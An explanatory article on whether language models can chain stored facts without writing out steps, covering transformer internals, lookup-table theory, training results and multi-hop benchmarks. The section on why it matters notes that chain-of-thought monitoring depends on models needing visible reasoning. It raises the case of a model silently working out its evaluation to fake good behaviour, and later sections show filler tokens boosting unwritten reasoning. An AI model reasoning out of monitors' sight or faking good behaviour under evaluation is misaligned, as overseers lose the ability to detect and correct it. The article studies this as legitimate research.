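# Can language models chain stored facts in a single forward pass? Multi-hop recall and the limits of lookup-table models

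## What does it mean to chain stored facts without writing out the steps?

Answering the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" takes two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and Yoko Ono was his spouse. A large language model (a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next) can usually answer a question about either fact alone. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the combined question as an example of one that models can answer if they first write that the performer is John Lennon, but often get wrong if they must name Yoko Ono immediately. This gap may be shrinking as models grow. If a model stores facts as separate entries in a table, having both entries is not enough by itself to produce the combined answer.

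Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Imagine, performer, John Lennon). The second fact here, (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono), has the object of the first as its subject. One retrieval of a stored fact is a hop, which makes this a two-hop question. John Lennon, whom the question depends on and never names, is the bridge entity. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, treat each relation as a function from a subject to its object. With e₁ for Imagine, e₂ for Lennon and e₃ for Ono, the two facts are r₁(e₁) = e₂ and r₂(e₂) = e₃, and the question asks for the value of the two functions applied in turn:

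r₂(r₁(e₁)) = e₃

A function returns a single value, so the notation suits only relations with one answer, or with one answer much better known than the rest. Lennon married twice, but the question works because Ono is much better known than his first wife. Longer chains follow the same pattern. A question with k hops applies k relations and passes through k − 1 bridge entities (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Layer-Order Inversion*). For example, "What is the birthplace of the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" has three hops and two bridges, Lennon and Ono.

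A model can answer correctly without going through the bridge. Ono's name appears near the title "Imagine" in many texts, so a model might take a shortcut and produce her name from that co-occurrence without retrieving Lennon. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) guards against this by also testing the incomplete prompts "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and it excludes the question if the model still gives Ono for either.

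### What happens in one forward pass

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the transformer as the dominant design for language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up an embedding for each token, a long list of numbers (a vector) that the model learned in training. The vectors then go through a stack of layers in a fixed order. GPT-3 has 96 layers.

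Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, and each part adds its output to the vector that came in. If x(ℓ) is the vector at some position after layer ℓ, then, leaving out some rescaling,

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) is the contribution of attention and m(ℓ) that of the MLP. The running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. One complete run, from input to next-token prediction, is a forward pass.

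Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. In the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the prediction comes from the position of "is", so anything the model has computed at "Imagine" must get there by attention. A position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that attention in a given layer can also use only what earlier layers have produced. For example, attention in layer 21 can use what the first 20 layers produced at "Imagine", but not what layer 30 will produce there.

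Unlike attention, the MLP works on one position at a time, and most evidence suggests that facts are usually stored there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) tested this on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 1,000 factual statements such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of". Adding noise to the subject's embedding lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. The researchers then restored the clean internal values one place at a time to see which ones raised that probability again. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

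Recall involves more than the MLP, though. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed single facts through GPT-2 and GPT-J by blocking attention between chosen positions and watching the prediction suffer. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they found a sequence of events:

1. MLPs in the early layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the subject's last token.
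2. Information about the relation (ownership) moves to the final position.
3. Attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute, "Apple", from the subject's position.

They saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions, and the attention heads involved (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) often stored subject–attribute pairs in their weights. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the MLP pattern in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that early attention layers contributed more in models based on Qwen. The claim that MLPs store facts is therefore a fair first approximation, with exceptions. Much of the theory starts from it, including *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which treats an MLP as a lookup table where one vector, the key, triggers another, the value.

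Two hops are harder than one because a model's layers run in a fixed order. Suppose the fact about the performer of "Imagine" is stored in layer 20 and the fact about Lennon's spouse in layer 10. When the model retrieves Lennon, it has already passed the layer that could have supplied Ono, and it can't return to that layer within the same forward pass. If the two facts were stored in the opposite order, this problem wouldn't arise. Balesni and colleagues, who give this example, add that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and more often if models store some facts in several places. Bad ordering alone could therefore explain why a model fails on many two-hop questions, but not why it fails on all of them.

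(The argument assumes that a model resolves hops one after another. That may be too tidy for longer chains: in questions of up to four hops, Liu and colleagues could sometimes decode the final answer from earlier layers than the bridge.)

### Why writing out the bridge makes the task easy

When the model can write out the steps, it first produces "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", one token per forward pass, and each new token joins the input for the next pass. Lennon's name then enters the first layer as embeddings and passes through every layer, so the model can use the fact about his spouse whether it is stored in layer 10 or layer 70. The model in effect only has to answer the one-hop question "Who is the spouse of John Lennon?", which it could already do.

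A chain of thought (CoT) is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. Latent reasoning, also called no-CoT or implicit reasoning, is reaching an answer that needs intermediate steps without writing them out. Experimenters elicit it by instructing the model. Balesni and colleagues, for example, tell it to answer directly, "without any other text before or after your answer". The model then has to produce the first token of its answer in the forward pass over the question. A longer question gives that pass more positions but no more layers.

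Writing out the steps may help in a second way. Inside a forward pass, the bridge entity exists only as a vector produced by some layer, and this vector need not resemble the one that the written name "John Lennon" would have supplied from the lower layers. If the model learned the fact about Lennon's spouse from texts that mention Lennon by name, that fact may be retrievable only from the written name's vector. Writing the name down and feeding it back in removes the mismatch. Balesni and colleagues propose this mismatch as a hypothesis but have not shown that it occurs.

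### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

The facts discussed so far are stored in a model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay the same from one question to the next. Facts can also appear in the prompt. Yang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that states that Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula and that the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder, then asks for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". Models can answer correctly without writing out any steps. They still have to combine two facts, but this is much easier because both are available as text from the first layer on, so attention can draw on them together without the MLPs having to retrieve either one first.

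*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a general weakness that extends well beyond two-hop questions. Models use information in the prompt flexibly but often fail to use knowledge in their weights as flexibly. A model's success at chaining facts in the prompt is therefore poor evidence that it can chain stored ones.

Any test of chaining has to control for the reversal curse, which is a language model's failure to retrieve a fact as "B is A" after learning it as "A is B". *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space". The model will not automatically be able to say who the first woman in space was.

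Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, then asked it for the name that matched a description. It answered correctly 96.7% of the time when the training text had put the description first, but essentially 0% of the time when the name had come first. Models can easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt, though. In 2026 experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues, models trained on ordinary next-token prediction still scored near zero on reversals. Models did much better when training sometimes hid the first entity and had them predict it, but their internal representations suggested that they had stored the two directions as separate entries, much as a lookup table would.

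A two-hop question can give a false negative if the model learned one of the facts in the wrong direction. A model that has seen the marriage only as "Yoko Ono's spouse is John Lennon" may fail to name the spouse of John Lennon even when asked directly. Its failure on the "Imagine" question would then not show whether it can chain facts. A sound experiment trains the model on each fact in the direction the two-hop question requires and checks that the model can answer each hop alone.

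### Why it matters whether models can do this

Whether language models can chain stored facts matters partly because it bears on how they hold knowledge in general. Yang and colleagues contrast a model that connects and traverses what it has stored with one that merely stores things redundantly. The first kind can answer the same questions with fewer stored facts. Suppose there are 1,000 songs by 100 performers, and 20 facts about each performer. A model that can chain needs 1,000 facts about songs and 2,000 about performers to answer 20,000 two-hop questions. A model that cannot chain needs a separate entry for each question it answers correctly, and it will have that entry only if the combination was stated in the training text.

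The same distinction determines what happens when someone edits a fact. Meng and colleagues developed a method that can make a model place the Space Needle in Paris by changing the weights of a single MLP layer. If the model works out the Space Needle's country from its city, its answer should then change to France without another edit. If it stores "the Space Needle is in the United States" separately, that fact stays unchanged, and the model places the Space Needle in both Paris and the United States. Yang and colleagues conclude that where models recall complex facts instead of inferring them, editing the basic facts can never be enough. They note that existing editing methods do tend to leave the dependent facts unchanged.

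Balesni and colleagues are motivated instead by oversight. Developers hope to catch misbehaviour in capable AI systems by reading their chains of thought, which works only to the extent that the systems need to write their reasoning down. If models could not manage even two hops silently, the many-step reasoning behind a seriously harmful act would probably have to appear in the text too, where a monitor could find it. But Balesni and colleagues caution that retrieving two pieces of trivia is a convenient stand-in for silent reasoning, and differs from the cases that worry people most, such as a model working out how its own evaluation operates in order to fake good behaviour. In those cases, most of the relevant facts may already be in the prompt, which is when models combine facts most easily.

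## Why does a lookup table that holds both facts not answer the combined question?

Theorists usually write the lookup-table model as a linear associative memory, a single matrix that holds many keys k at once, together with the values v that they trigger. For the fact about "Imagine", the key stands for the song together with the relation "performer", and the value stands for John Lennon. Each of the n facts contributes an outer product v kᵀ, a grid that multiplies every number in v by every number in k, and the memory is the sum of these grids:

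W = v(1)k(1)ᵀ + v(2)k(2)ᵀ + … + v(n)k(n)ᵀ

To look up fact j, the network multiplies W by the key k(j). Each term then becomes a stored value times the dot product k(i) · k(j), which measures how closely two keys resemble each other:

W k(j) = [k(j) · k(j)] v(j) + the sum over all other facts i of [k(i) · k(j)] v(i)

If every key has length 1, the first term is exactly the correct value. Each of the other terms is interference and adds another stored value, in proportion to how similar that value's key is to the one being looked up.

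Interference would vanish if all the keys were at right angles, but a space with d dimensions has room for only d such directions. Random directions come close enough, because the dot product of two random unit vectors averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d, or about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in small transformers trained on invented facts. Most pairs of token embeddings were nearly at right angles, even when there were far more tokens than dimensions.

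The output layer then scores each possible answer by the dot product between its code and the result of the lookup. With 10,000 facts and random codes in 1,000 dimensions, the right answer scores about 1, give or take 0.1, while the highest-scoring wrong answer reaches about 0.4. The memory therefore retrieves the right answer even though it holds ten times as many facts as it has dimensions.

### Storage is not the bottleneck

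How far can this go? Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that with random codes the sum of outer products retrieves every fact correctly as long as d² exceeds the number of facts by a logarithmic factor. Since W contains d² numbers, its capacity is close to proportional to its parameter count. With codes at exact right angles, it could hold only d facts. (The theorem assumes that no two keys share an answer. Without that assumption, capacity can fall back to about d.)

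An MLP can serve as the same kind of memory, and its capacity is again nearly proportional to its size. In Nichani and colleagues' construction, it returns roughly the sum of v(i) [k(i) · x]ᵖ for an input x, where p is a whole number that grows slowly with the size of the MLP. Raising k(i) · x to the power p suppresses interference. With p = 3, a perfect match still counts as 1, but a chance resemblance of 0.03 shrinks to about 0.00003.

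They then asked what a complete one-layer transformer could store. Their test prompts hide a subject token and a relation token among random noise tokens, and the model has to produce the matching answer. In one design, attention picks out the subject and the relation and adds their codes together, and the MLP maps the sum to the answer. Another design has no MLP. If the prompt contains "France" and "capital", attention maps "France" to a mixture of every answer stored about France, and "capital" to a mixture of every capital. Paris is the only answer in both mixtures, so it scores highest.

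Either design can reach 100% accuracy once its attention parameters or its MLP parameters are roughly proportional to the number of facts, provided that attention also has enough capacity to separate subjects and relations from noise. When Nichani and colleagues trained models of many different shapes, the number of facts a model could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew linearly with its total parameter count. More attention parameters could make up for a smaller MLP, or the reverse. No other scheme could do much better, because the weights must hold enough information to tell the answers apart.

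A transformer can store single facts about as efficiently as possible. But the task tests only single retrievals, so a model with a perfect score may still fail when it must use one answer as the subject of the next question.

### Two lookups in a row

Write a for the song together with the relation "performer", b for John Lennon and c for Yoko Ono. To keep the algebra short, leave out the relation "spouse" for the moment, so that the key for Lennon alone brings back Ono. One layer stores the first fact and a later layer stores the second:

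W₁ = v(b)k(a)ᵀ + other facts

W₂ = v(c)k(b)ᵀ + other facts

The first lookup works as before, and W₁k(a) is approximately v(b). The later layer therefore receives the value vector for Lennon, whereas the fact about his spouse responds to the key vector k(b). Multiplying gives

W₂v(b) = [k(b) · v(b)] v(c) + the sum over all other facts j of [k(j) · v(b)] v(j)

The weight on Ono now depends on k(b) · v(b), which measures how similar the two codes for Lennon are. The value v(b) has to make the output layer produce Lennon's name, while the network computes the key k(b) when it reads that name in a text. If the two are unrelated unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, their dot product is of order 0.03 and is as likely to be negative as positive. The weights on all the other answers are of the same order, so Ono has no advantage over anyone else's spouse. In a table of 10,000 facts, she gets the largest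 weight about once in 10,000 tries.

If k(b) = v(b), by contrast, Ono's weight is 1 and the others stay near 0.03. Even if the dot product of k(b) and v(b) were only 0.5, a table of 1,000 random facts would answer practically every such question correctly, and a table of 10,000 would answer about four in five.

Testing each hop alone does not reveal this problem. Asking who performed "Imagine" reads out W₁k(a), and asking for the spouse of John Lennon reads out W₂k(b). Both results can be correct even when W₂v(b), the product that the combined question needs, is noise.

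Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, looked for this mismatch in a trained network. They trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch on synthetic facts and then used patching, which replaces one of the network's internal vectors with a vector from another run. They gave the model a subject and a first relation, and took the internal vector from the position where it was about to name the bridge. They then put that vector where the bridge's name would have been in a second-hop question. If the network treated the vector and the name as equivalent, it would have given the final answer. For facts that training had never combined, it failed completely, whichever layer they took the vector from.

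Balesni and colleagues hypothesized that large models have this mismatch, but a small model trained on bare triples may exaggerate it. Ordinary text often repeats names, and a model that learns to copy a name gets some practice connecting the name's input code with its output code. Lin and colleagues think this partly explains why pretrained models can chain some facts.

### What chaining needs besides the facts

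A mismatch between codes has a simple remedy. The network needs a translation T that turns each entity's value vector into its key vector, and T can itself be an associative memory:

T = the sum over entities j of k(j)v(j)ᵀ

Since T v(b) is approximately k(b), the product W₂ T W₁ k(a) is approximately v(c), the code for Yoko Ono. T needs one entry for each bridge entity, however many facts involve it. In the earlier example of 1,000 songs by 100 performers, 100 extra entries would be enough to connect all the stored facts. T doesn't have to be a separate matrix. For example, the first table could return the sum v(b) + k(b), or the network could use the same code for v(b) and k(b).

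Some theorists define an associative memory so that each entity has a single embedding. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) use that embedding as a key when the entity is the input and as a value when it is the answer. Multiplying by the same matrix twice then leads from "Imagine" to Lennon and from Lennon to Ono, with no need to translate Lennon's value into a key in between.

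Even if the codes match, the ordering problem from the previous section remains. The second lookup has to happen in a later layer than the first, so the model needs the fact about Lennon's spouse in that later layer. This may require a second copy of the fact, which takes up storage.

Interference also builds up from one lookup to the next. In the example with 10,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions, the first lookup returns the wanted value plus an interference vector about three times as long. This does no harm for a one-hop question, because the output layer picks the possible answer that best matches the result. But a second linear lookup receives the whole mixture. If the second table also holds 10,000 facts, the best wrong answer would score about 1.4 and the right answer only 1, even with perfectly matched codes. Chaining therefore works best if something cleans up the first result before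 the second lookup. An MLP memory can do this because it suppresses weak resemblances.

The network also has to use the right relation at each step, which the two-hop algebra above left out. Suppose it forms keys as Nichani and colleagues do in their MLP design, by adding the code for the subject to the code for the relation. "The mother of the spouse of John Lennon" is his mother-in-law, while "the spouse of the mother of John Lennon" is his father. If the network adds up the codes for Lennon, "mother" and "spouse", it gets the same vector for both questions. That vector is equally similar to the keys for Lennon's mother and Lennon's spouse, so the lookup returns a mixture of the two answers. To answer correctly, the network has to determine from the word order which relation to apply first, and keep the other one out of the key until the second lookup. The residual stream makes this harder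 because it carries the original subject and both relations along with the retrieved bridge.

A transformer can have all of these parts. For example, the translation T could sit between two layers like the ones Nichani and colleagues construct. Attention in the lower layer selects the song and "performer", and the MLP returns Lennon. After the translation, attention in the upper layer adds "spouse" and the second MLP returns Ono. Lookup tables can therefore represent two-hop recall, so a model's failure on such questions doesn't by itself show that transformers are incapable of it. It is harder to explain why training would produce the extra parts.

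### Why training on single facts does not build the missing parts

Training adjusts weights to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the next token. The loss for the fact about "Imagine" depends on W₁k(a), and the loss for the fact about Lennon's spouse depends on W₂k(b). Neither loss depends on W₂v(b), so training does not push the two codes for Lennon, k(b) and v(b), closer together or create a translation between them.

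Nichani and colleagues showed that, for a simple loss that rewards a high score for the right answer, one step of gradient descent (the standard procedure for adjusting weights) produces exactly the sum of outer products that makes up such a memory. The step adds v kᵀ for each training pair and nothing else. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that with the loss language models normally use, small networks could form a lookup table in two steps.

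The single facts constrain the codes very little. Suppose a network answers every one-hop question correctly, and its input and output codes are free to differ. Applying the same arbitrary rotation to all the output codes, both in the memory and in the output layer that scores the answers, leaves their dot products unchanged, so every one-hop prediction stays the same. But k(b) · v(b) can take almost any value, depending on the rotation. Networks that can chain therefore have exactly the same training loss as the far more numerous ones that can't. Any preference for those that can chain would have to come from somewhere else, such as the starting weights, other training text, or a tendency of gradient descent to favour some solutions over others.

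Zhu and colleagues analysed how a one-layer transformer learns, using triples of entities A, B and C. Facts take the form "A → B" or "B → C", and a separate arrow marks the indirect conclusion "A ⇝ C". For some triples, the training data contain all three statements. For the test triples, they contain only the two direct facts. The theorem holds for a vocabulary of M tokens, with M much larger than 100, and for a suitable learning rate. As training continues, the probabilities for a test triple behave as follows:

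- p(B | A →) approaches 1
- p(C | B →) approaches 1
- p(C | A ⇝) never exceeds 1/M

The model learns both facts almost perfectly, but it is no more likely to produce the conclusion than a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Zhu and colleagues call this intransitivity, meaning that strengthening the weights from A to B and from B to C does not strengthen the weight from A to C.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. All weights start at zero, and training directly changes a table of token-to-token scores, as though every token had its own dimension. The last token of a prompt cannot attend to itself, so in a two-token prompt the arrow has no influence on the prediction. The model must therefore answer "A ⇝" exactly as it answers "A →", with B. It also has only one layer, so there is no later layer in which to perform a second lookup. The theorem is best read narrowly, as showing that learning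 A → B and B → C does not also write an entry for A → C into the table. It is little evidence about whether a deeper network would learn to chain.

Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 24 layers on 140 complete triples, plus the two direct facts from each of 60 others. The models learned the training sentences nearly perfectly, but on the 60 missing conclusions they did no better than random guessing. The result held with 12 and 48 layers and with vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens. The models had plenty of layers for two lookups, and their training data included 140 examples of what the indirect arrow meant. But networks this large can memorise 140 conclusions, so the experiment doesn't show whether many more examples would change the result.

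In one variant, the models did produce the missing conclusions. Each entity consisted of two tokens, a letter for its role and a number shared by its triple, so A7 led to B7 and B7 to C7. A model could complete "A7 ⇝" by keeping the number and changing the letter, without retrieving B7. Real names seldom follow such a pattern. For example, the spelling of "Imagine" gives no clue to Yoko Ono. Zhu and colleagues also limit their claim to facts learned separately. If both steps appear in one training sequence, a model may learn the link from A to C directly.

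Two later analyses allow more realistic learning and still find that models fail on the combined questions. In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) studied a simplified one-layer transformer with random starting weights and trainable attention, trained on N facts for each hop. They proved that the model fits all the single facts, yet its error rate on the combined questions stays at 1 − 1/N throughout training, the same as guessing among N answers. According to their proof, the model fails because its internal vectors for a subject and for its bridge remain almost at right angles. In a GPT-2 model they trained on the same kind of data, the two vectors had a similarity of 0.016, where 1 means identical directions, and accuracy on the combined questions was 0%.

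Their test question leaves out the first relation, however, so a model that chained the facts properly might well fail it. The question corresponds to "The spouse of Imagine is", one of the incomplete prompts that Biran and colleagues used to detect shortcuts.

Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by including both relations in the question. Their theorem covers an even simpler network, which adds up the embeddings of the tokens in the prompt and multiplies the sum by one matrix. If such a network trains only on single facts, the right answer to every two-hop question scores lower than some wrong answer. The proof relies on a symmetry in the training data, which connects a subject with its own final answer no more than with the final answers of other subjects. The solution that training favours therefore treats all these answers alike. Both groups found that the result changes when training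 also includes examples that map each bridge entity to itself.

Models fail in much the same way when the facts come as sentences instead of bare triples. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birthday, a university and a closest friend, among other details. After fine-tuning on single-fact questions, the model answered 97% of these correctly for a held-out group of people. It answered only about 1% of questions correctly when they combined facts, such as when someone's closest friend was born. The friend's name appeared both as the answer to one question and as the subject of other sentences, but this wasn't enough for the model to connect the two uses.

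Training on combined questions rewards chaining facts, but chaining can still be hard to learn. If the network is trained only on the final answer, a solution that gets one hop right may score no better than one that gets none right, so training doesn't reward partial progress. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the search for a solution should therefore become exponentially harder with the number of hops, which makes two hops a fairly mild case. Consistent with this, their models failed to learn longer chains when the researchers froze the embeddings, which forced the models to rely on a lookup table. When the embeddings could change, similar models learned chains of up to ten hops, apparently because the embeddings came to reflect how the facts are connected.

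## How well do today's models answer multi-hop questions without writing out the steps?

The small networks described above mostly failed to chain facts that training had never combined. Large pretrained models do better and have improved quickly. In 2024 the best of them could reliably chain two facts only for certain kinds of facts. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, could answer some questions with four or five hops more often than not. However, scores depend so much on the choice of facts that they mean little unless the reader knows which questions were asked.

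### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues introduced the standard measure in 2022 and called it the compositionality gap. A tester asks the model about each hop alone and then asks the combined question. Only the cases where the model gets both single hops right count:

gap = (both hops right, combined answer wrong) / (both hops right)

Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models failed to answer about 40% of the questions that required combining two facts they knew. For example, a model that knew both facts behind 80 questions would answer about 48 of them correctly. This gap did not narrow with size, because larger models knew more single facts but were no better at combining them.

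Newer models improve somewhat with size. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured how often models failed to combine steps they could do separately, using four tasks with 100 examples each. This failure rate fell from 72% to 39% between the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) and the largest (405 billion), and from 74% to 49% between OLMo 2 models of 1 billion and 32 billion. The gains shrank as models grew, and going from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters brought none. Models that reason before answering had lower failure rates, down to 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini.

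*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three open models with one to two billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, got all 40 single hops right but only 12 of the 20 combined questions in their first phrasing. The typical error was to answer with the bridge, for example "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, which means the model had apparently completed only the first hop.

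*Composition Collapse* (2026) points out a weakness in this measure. A model may answer a single-hop question correctly once without recalling the fact reliably, and the measure then wrongly counts its failure on the combined question as a failure to combine facts. *Composition Collapse* therefore counts a failure only if the model recalls the individual facts reliably and has already stated them one at a time. Many failures remain under this stricter test. Two methods of post-training (the training that follows pretraining) produced models whose stability on single facts differed by less than two percentage points, but whose rates of such failures differed by more than 40 points. Unreliable recall can't explain a difference that large. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the failures as unstable across domains and settings.

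### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The compositionality gap can also make a model look better at multi-hop reasoning than it is, because some correct answers come from shortcuts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that chains the facts retrieves 1984, then that year's host, the United States. But a model could also answer correctly without retrieving 1984. It may have learned to connect Johansson directly with the United States, because the two names appear together in many documents. Or it may ignore Johansson and complete the words "the country of" with a country that often follows them.

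Most of the questions in Press and colleagues' dataset, Compositional Celebrities, were open to the first kind of shortcut. Yang and colleagues searched a large public training corpus for documents that mention both the celebrity and the answer, and found at least one for 85% of the 8,693 questions. They found one for 100% of the questions about the capital of the celebrity's country, and for 21% of those about the country's name in Urdu. A correct answer to a question open to this shortcut is weak evidence that the model chained facts, though it may have done so.

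To get stronger evidence, Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES. They generated about 100,000 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, then discarded every question whose first and last entities appeared together, under any of their names, in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. About 32,000 questions survived, and further trimming left 7,232. They also removed two kinds of question that a document search can miss:

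- **The name gives away the bridge.** "University of Washington" points to the United States, so a question that starts from it is close to a one-hop question. For questions with a country as the bridge, Yang and colleagues had two language models guess the country from the name alone, and dropped the question if either guessed right.
- **A simpler fact leads to the same answer.** The Johansson question fails here, because she was also born in the United States.

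For each model, Yang and colleagues then excluded the questions it could guess, which they identified using incomplete prompts like those of Biran and colleagues. They also excluded cases where the model wrote the bridge before the answer. Models appeared to succeed about three times as often on a similar dataset without these precautions.

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. The two best gave these shares of correct answers when they knew both single facts:

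| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Bridge is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Bridge is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The overall figures are low because about 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge. The document search removed a far larger share of the country questions, leaving only 166. The same models would have looked good at latent reasoning on a dataset with the opposite mix. GPT-4o answered 92.8% of all the questions correctly with chain of thought, so it could answer most of the year questions when it wrote out the steps. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step "internally" did not help, and it scored 6.1%.

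### Why would countries be easier than years?

Yang and colleagues first checked for remaining shortcuts by searching Google for web pages that mention both the first and the last entity of each country question. When they removed the questions with such pages, the success rate fell by only about 3% of its previous value. The models seem to chain facts through countries, and the bridge also shows up more often in a model's internal vectors on these questions.

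They tentatively suggest that this is because pretraining text combines facts about countries more often. A text about a university may mention its country and then state another fact about that country, whereas few texts move from a person's year of birth to that year's Nobel laureate in chemistry. The model would then have practiced using a country as a bridge, even if it never saw the particular combination in the test. Yang and colleagues stress that nobody has tested this for pretraining. In Karmim and colleagues' experiment with invented people, a model knew the single facts but could rarely combine them, which is at least consistent with this explanation.

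The most direct evidence that ordinary pretraining can produce chaining comes from OLMo 7B, whose developers published all of its training text in order. This allowed Yang and colleagues to select questions whose first and last entities had never appeared in the same training sequence. They found 110 such questions where the model knew both facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of the 110 combined questions (12%) correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it did so only after learning both single facts, as one would expect from chaining. The success rate is low, and OLMo 7B is a fairly small model.

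### Harder questions for newer models

A 2026 test makes shortcuts unlikely in another way. It uses a number to link unrelated facts that hardly anyone has a reason to write down together. For example, it asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died.

Each question first requires a number, such as an element's atomic number, a famous person's age at death or a state's seat count in the US House of Representatives. That number then identifies the state that joined the union in that position, the element with that atomic number, or the winner of a prize in the year 1900 plus that number. A third hop can ask for the state's motto or the winner's year of birth, and some answers are numbers that lead to a fourth hop. The questions avoid phrases so familiar that they are almost names, such as "the 17th US president" for Andrew Johnson, because a question that starts from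 one has one hop fewer than it seems to.

Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%. The models did much better than that on two hops, but only the best did on three:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 9.7% | 3.9% |

On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. Adding a third hop cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy to a little over half of its two-hop level. Another drop of the same proportion would have left it at about 19% on four hops, so the fourth hop seems to have reduced its accuracy proportionally more than the third did.

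Missing knowledge explains very little of the difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first. Without reasoning, it did worse than the older Opus 4, so newer models are not always better at this. The difficulty also comes more from chaining facts than from the number of facts. Models did better at adding up several numbers, which they can retrieve in parallel, than at chaining the same number of facts.

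The results can't be compared directly with those from SOCRATES, because the questions differ. But in many of the newer questions the intermediate answer is a year, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost always failed on such questions. Accuracy also still depends on which facts the questions use. On a set of two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

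### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 had some help in reaching these scores. After the question, the prompt counted from 1 to 300, and only then did the model have to answer. The numbers are filler tokens, meaning text that is the same for every question and carries no information about any of them. Without them, both models did worse:

| Model | Two hops, without → with filler | Three hops, without → with filler |
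|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% → 60% | 18% → 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% → 31% | 5% → 7% |

Repeating the question several times helps about as much.

According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), the older models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks with filler than without it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that Claude 3 Opus was the first model to gain measurably. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, a count to 300 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%, and showing it the problem five times had the same effect. Dots or meaningless Latin worked nearly as well as numbers. Very long filler often made performance worse.

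The filler tokens are part of the input, so the model still doesn't write out any steps. Like a longer question, they add positions but no layers. Each filler token has its own vector in every layer and can draw on the question through attention, so the model could use these positions to run more retrievals in parallel or to try the same one several times.

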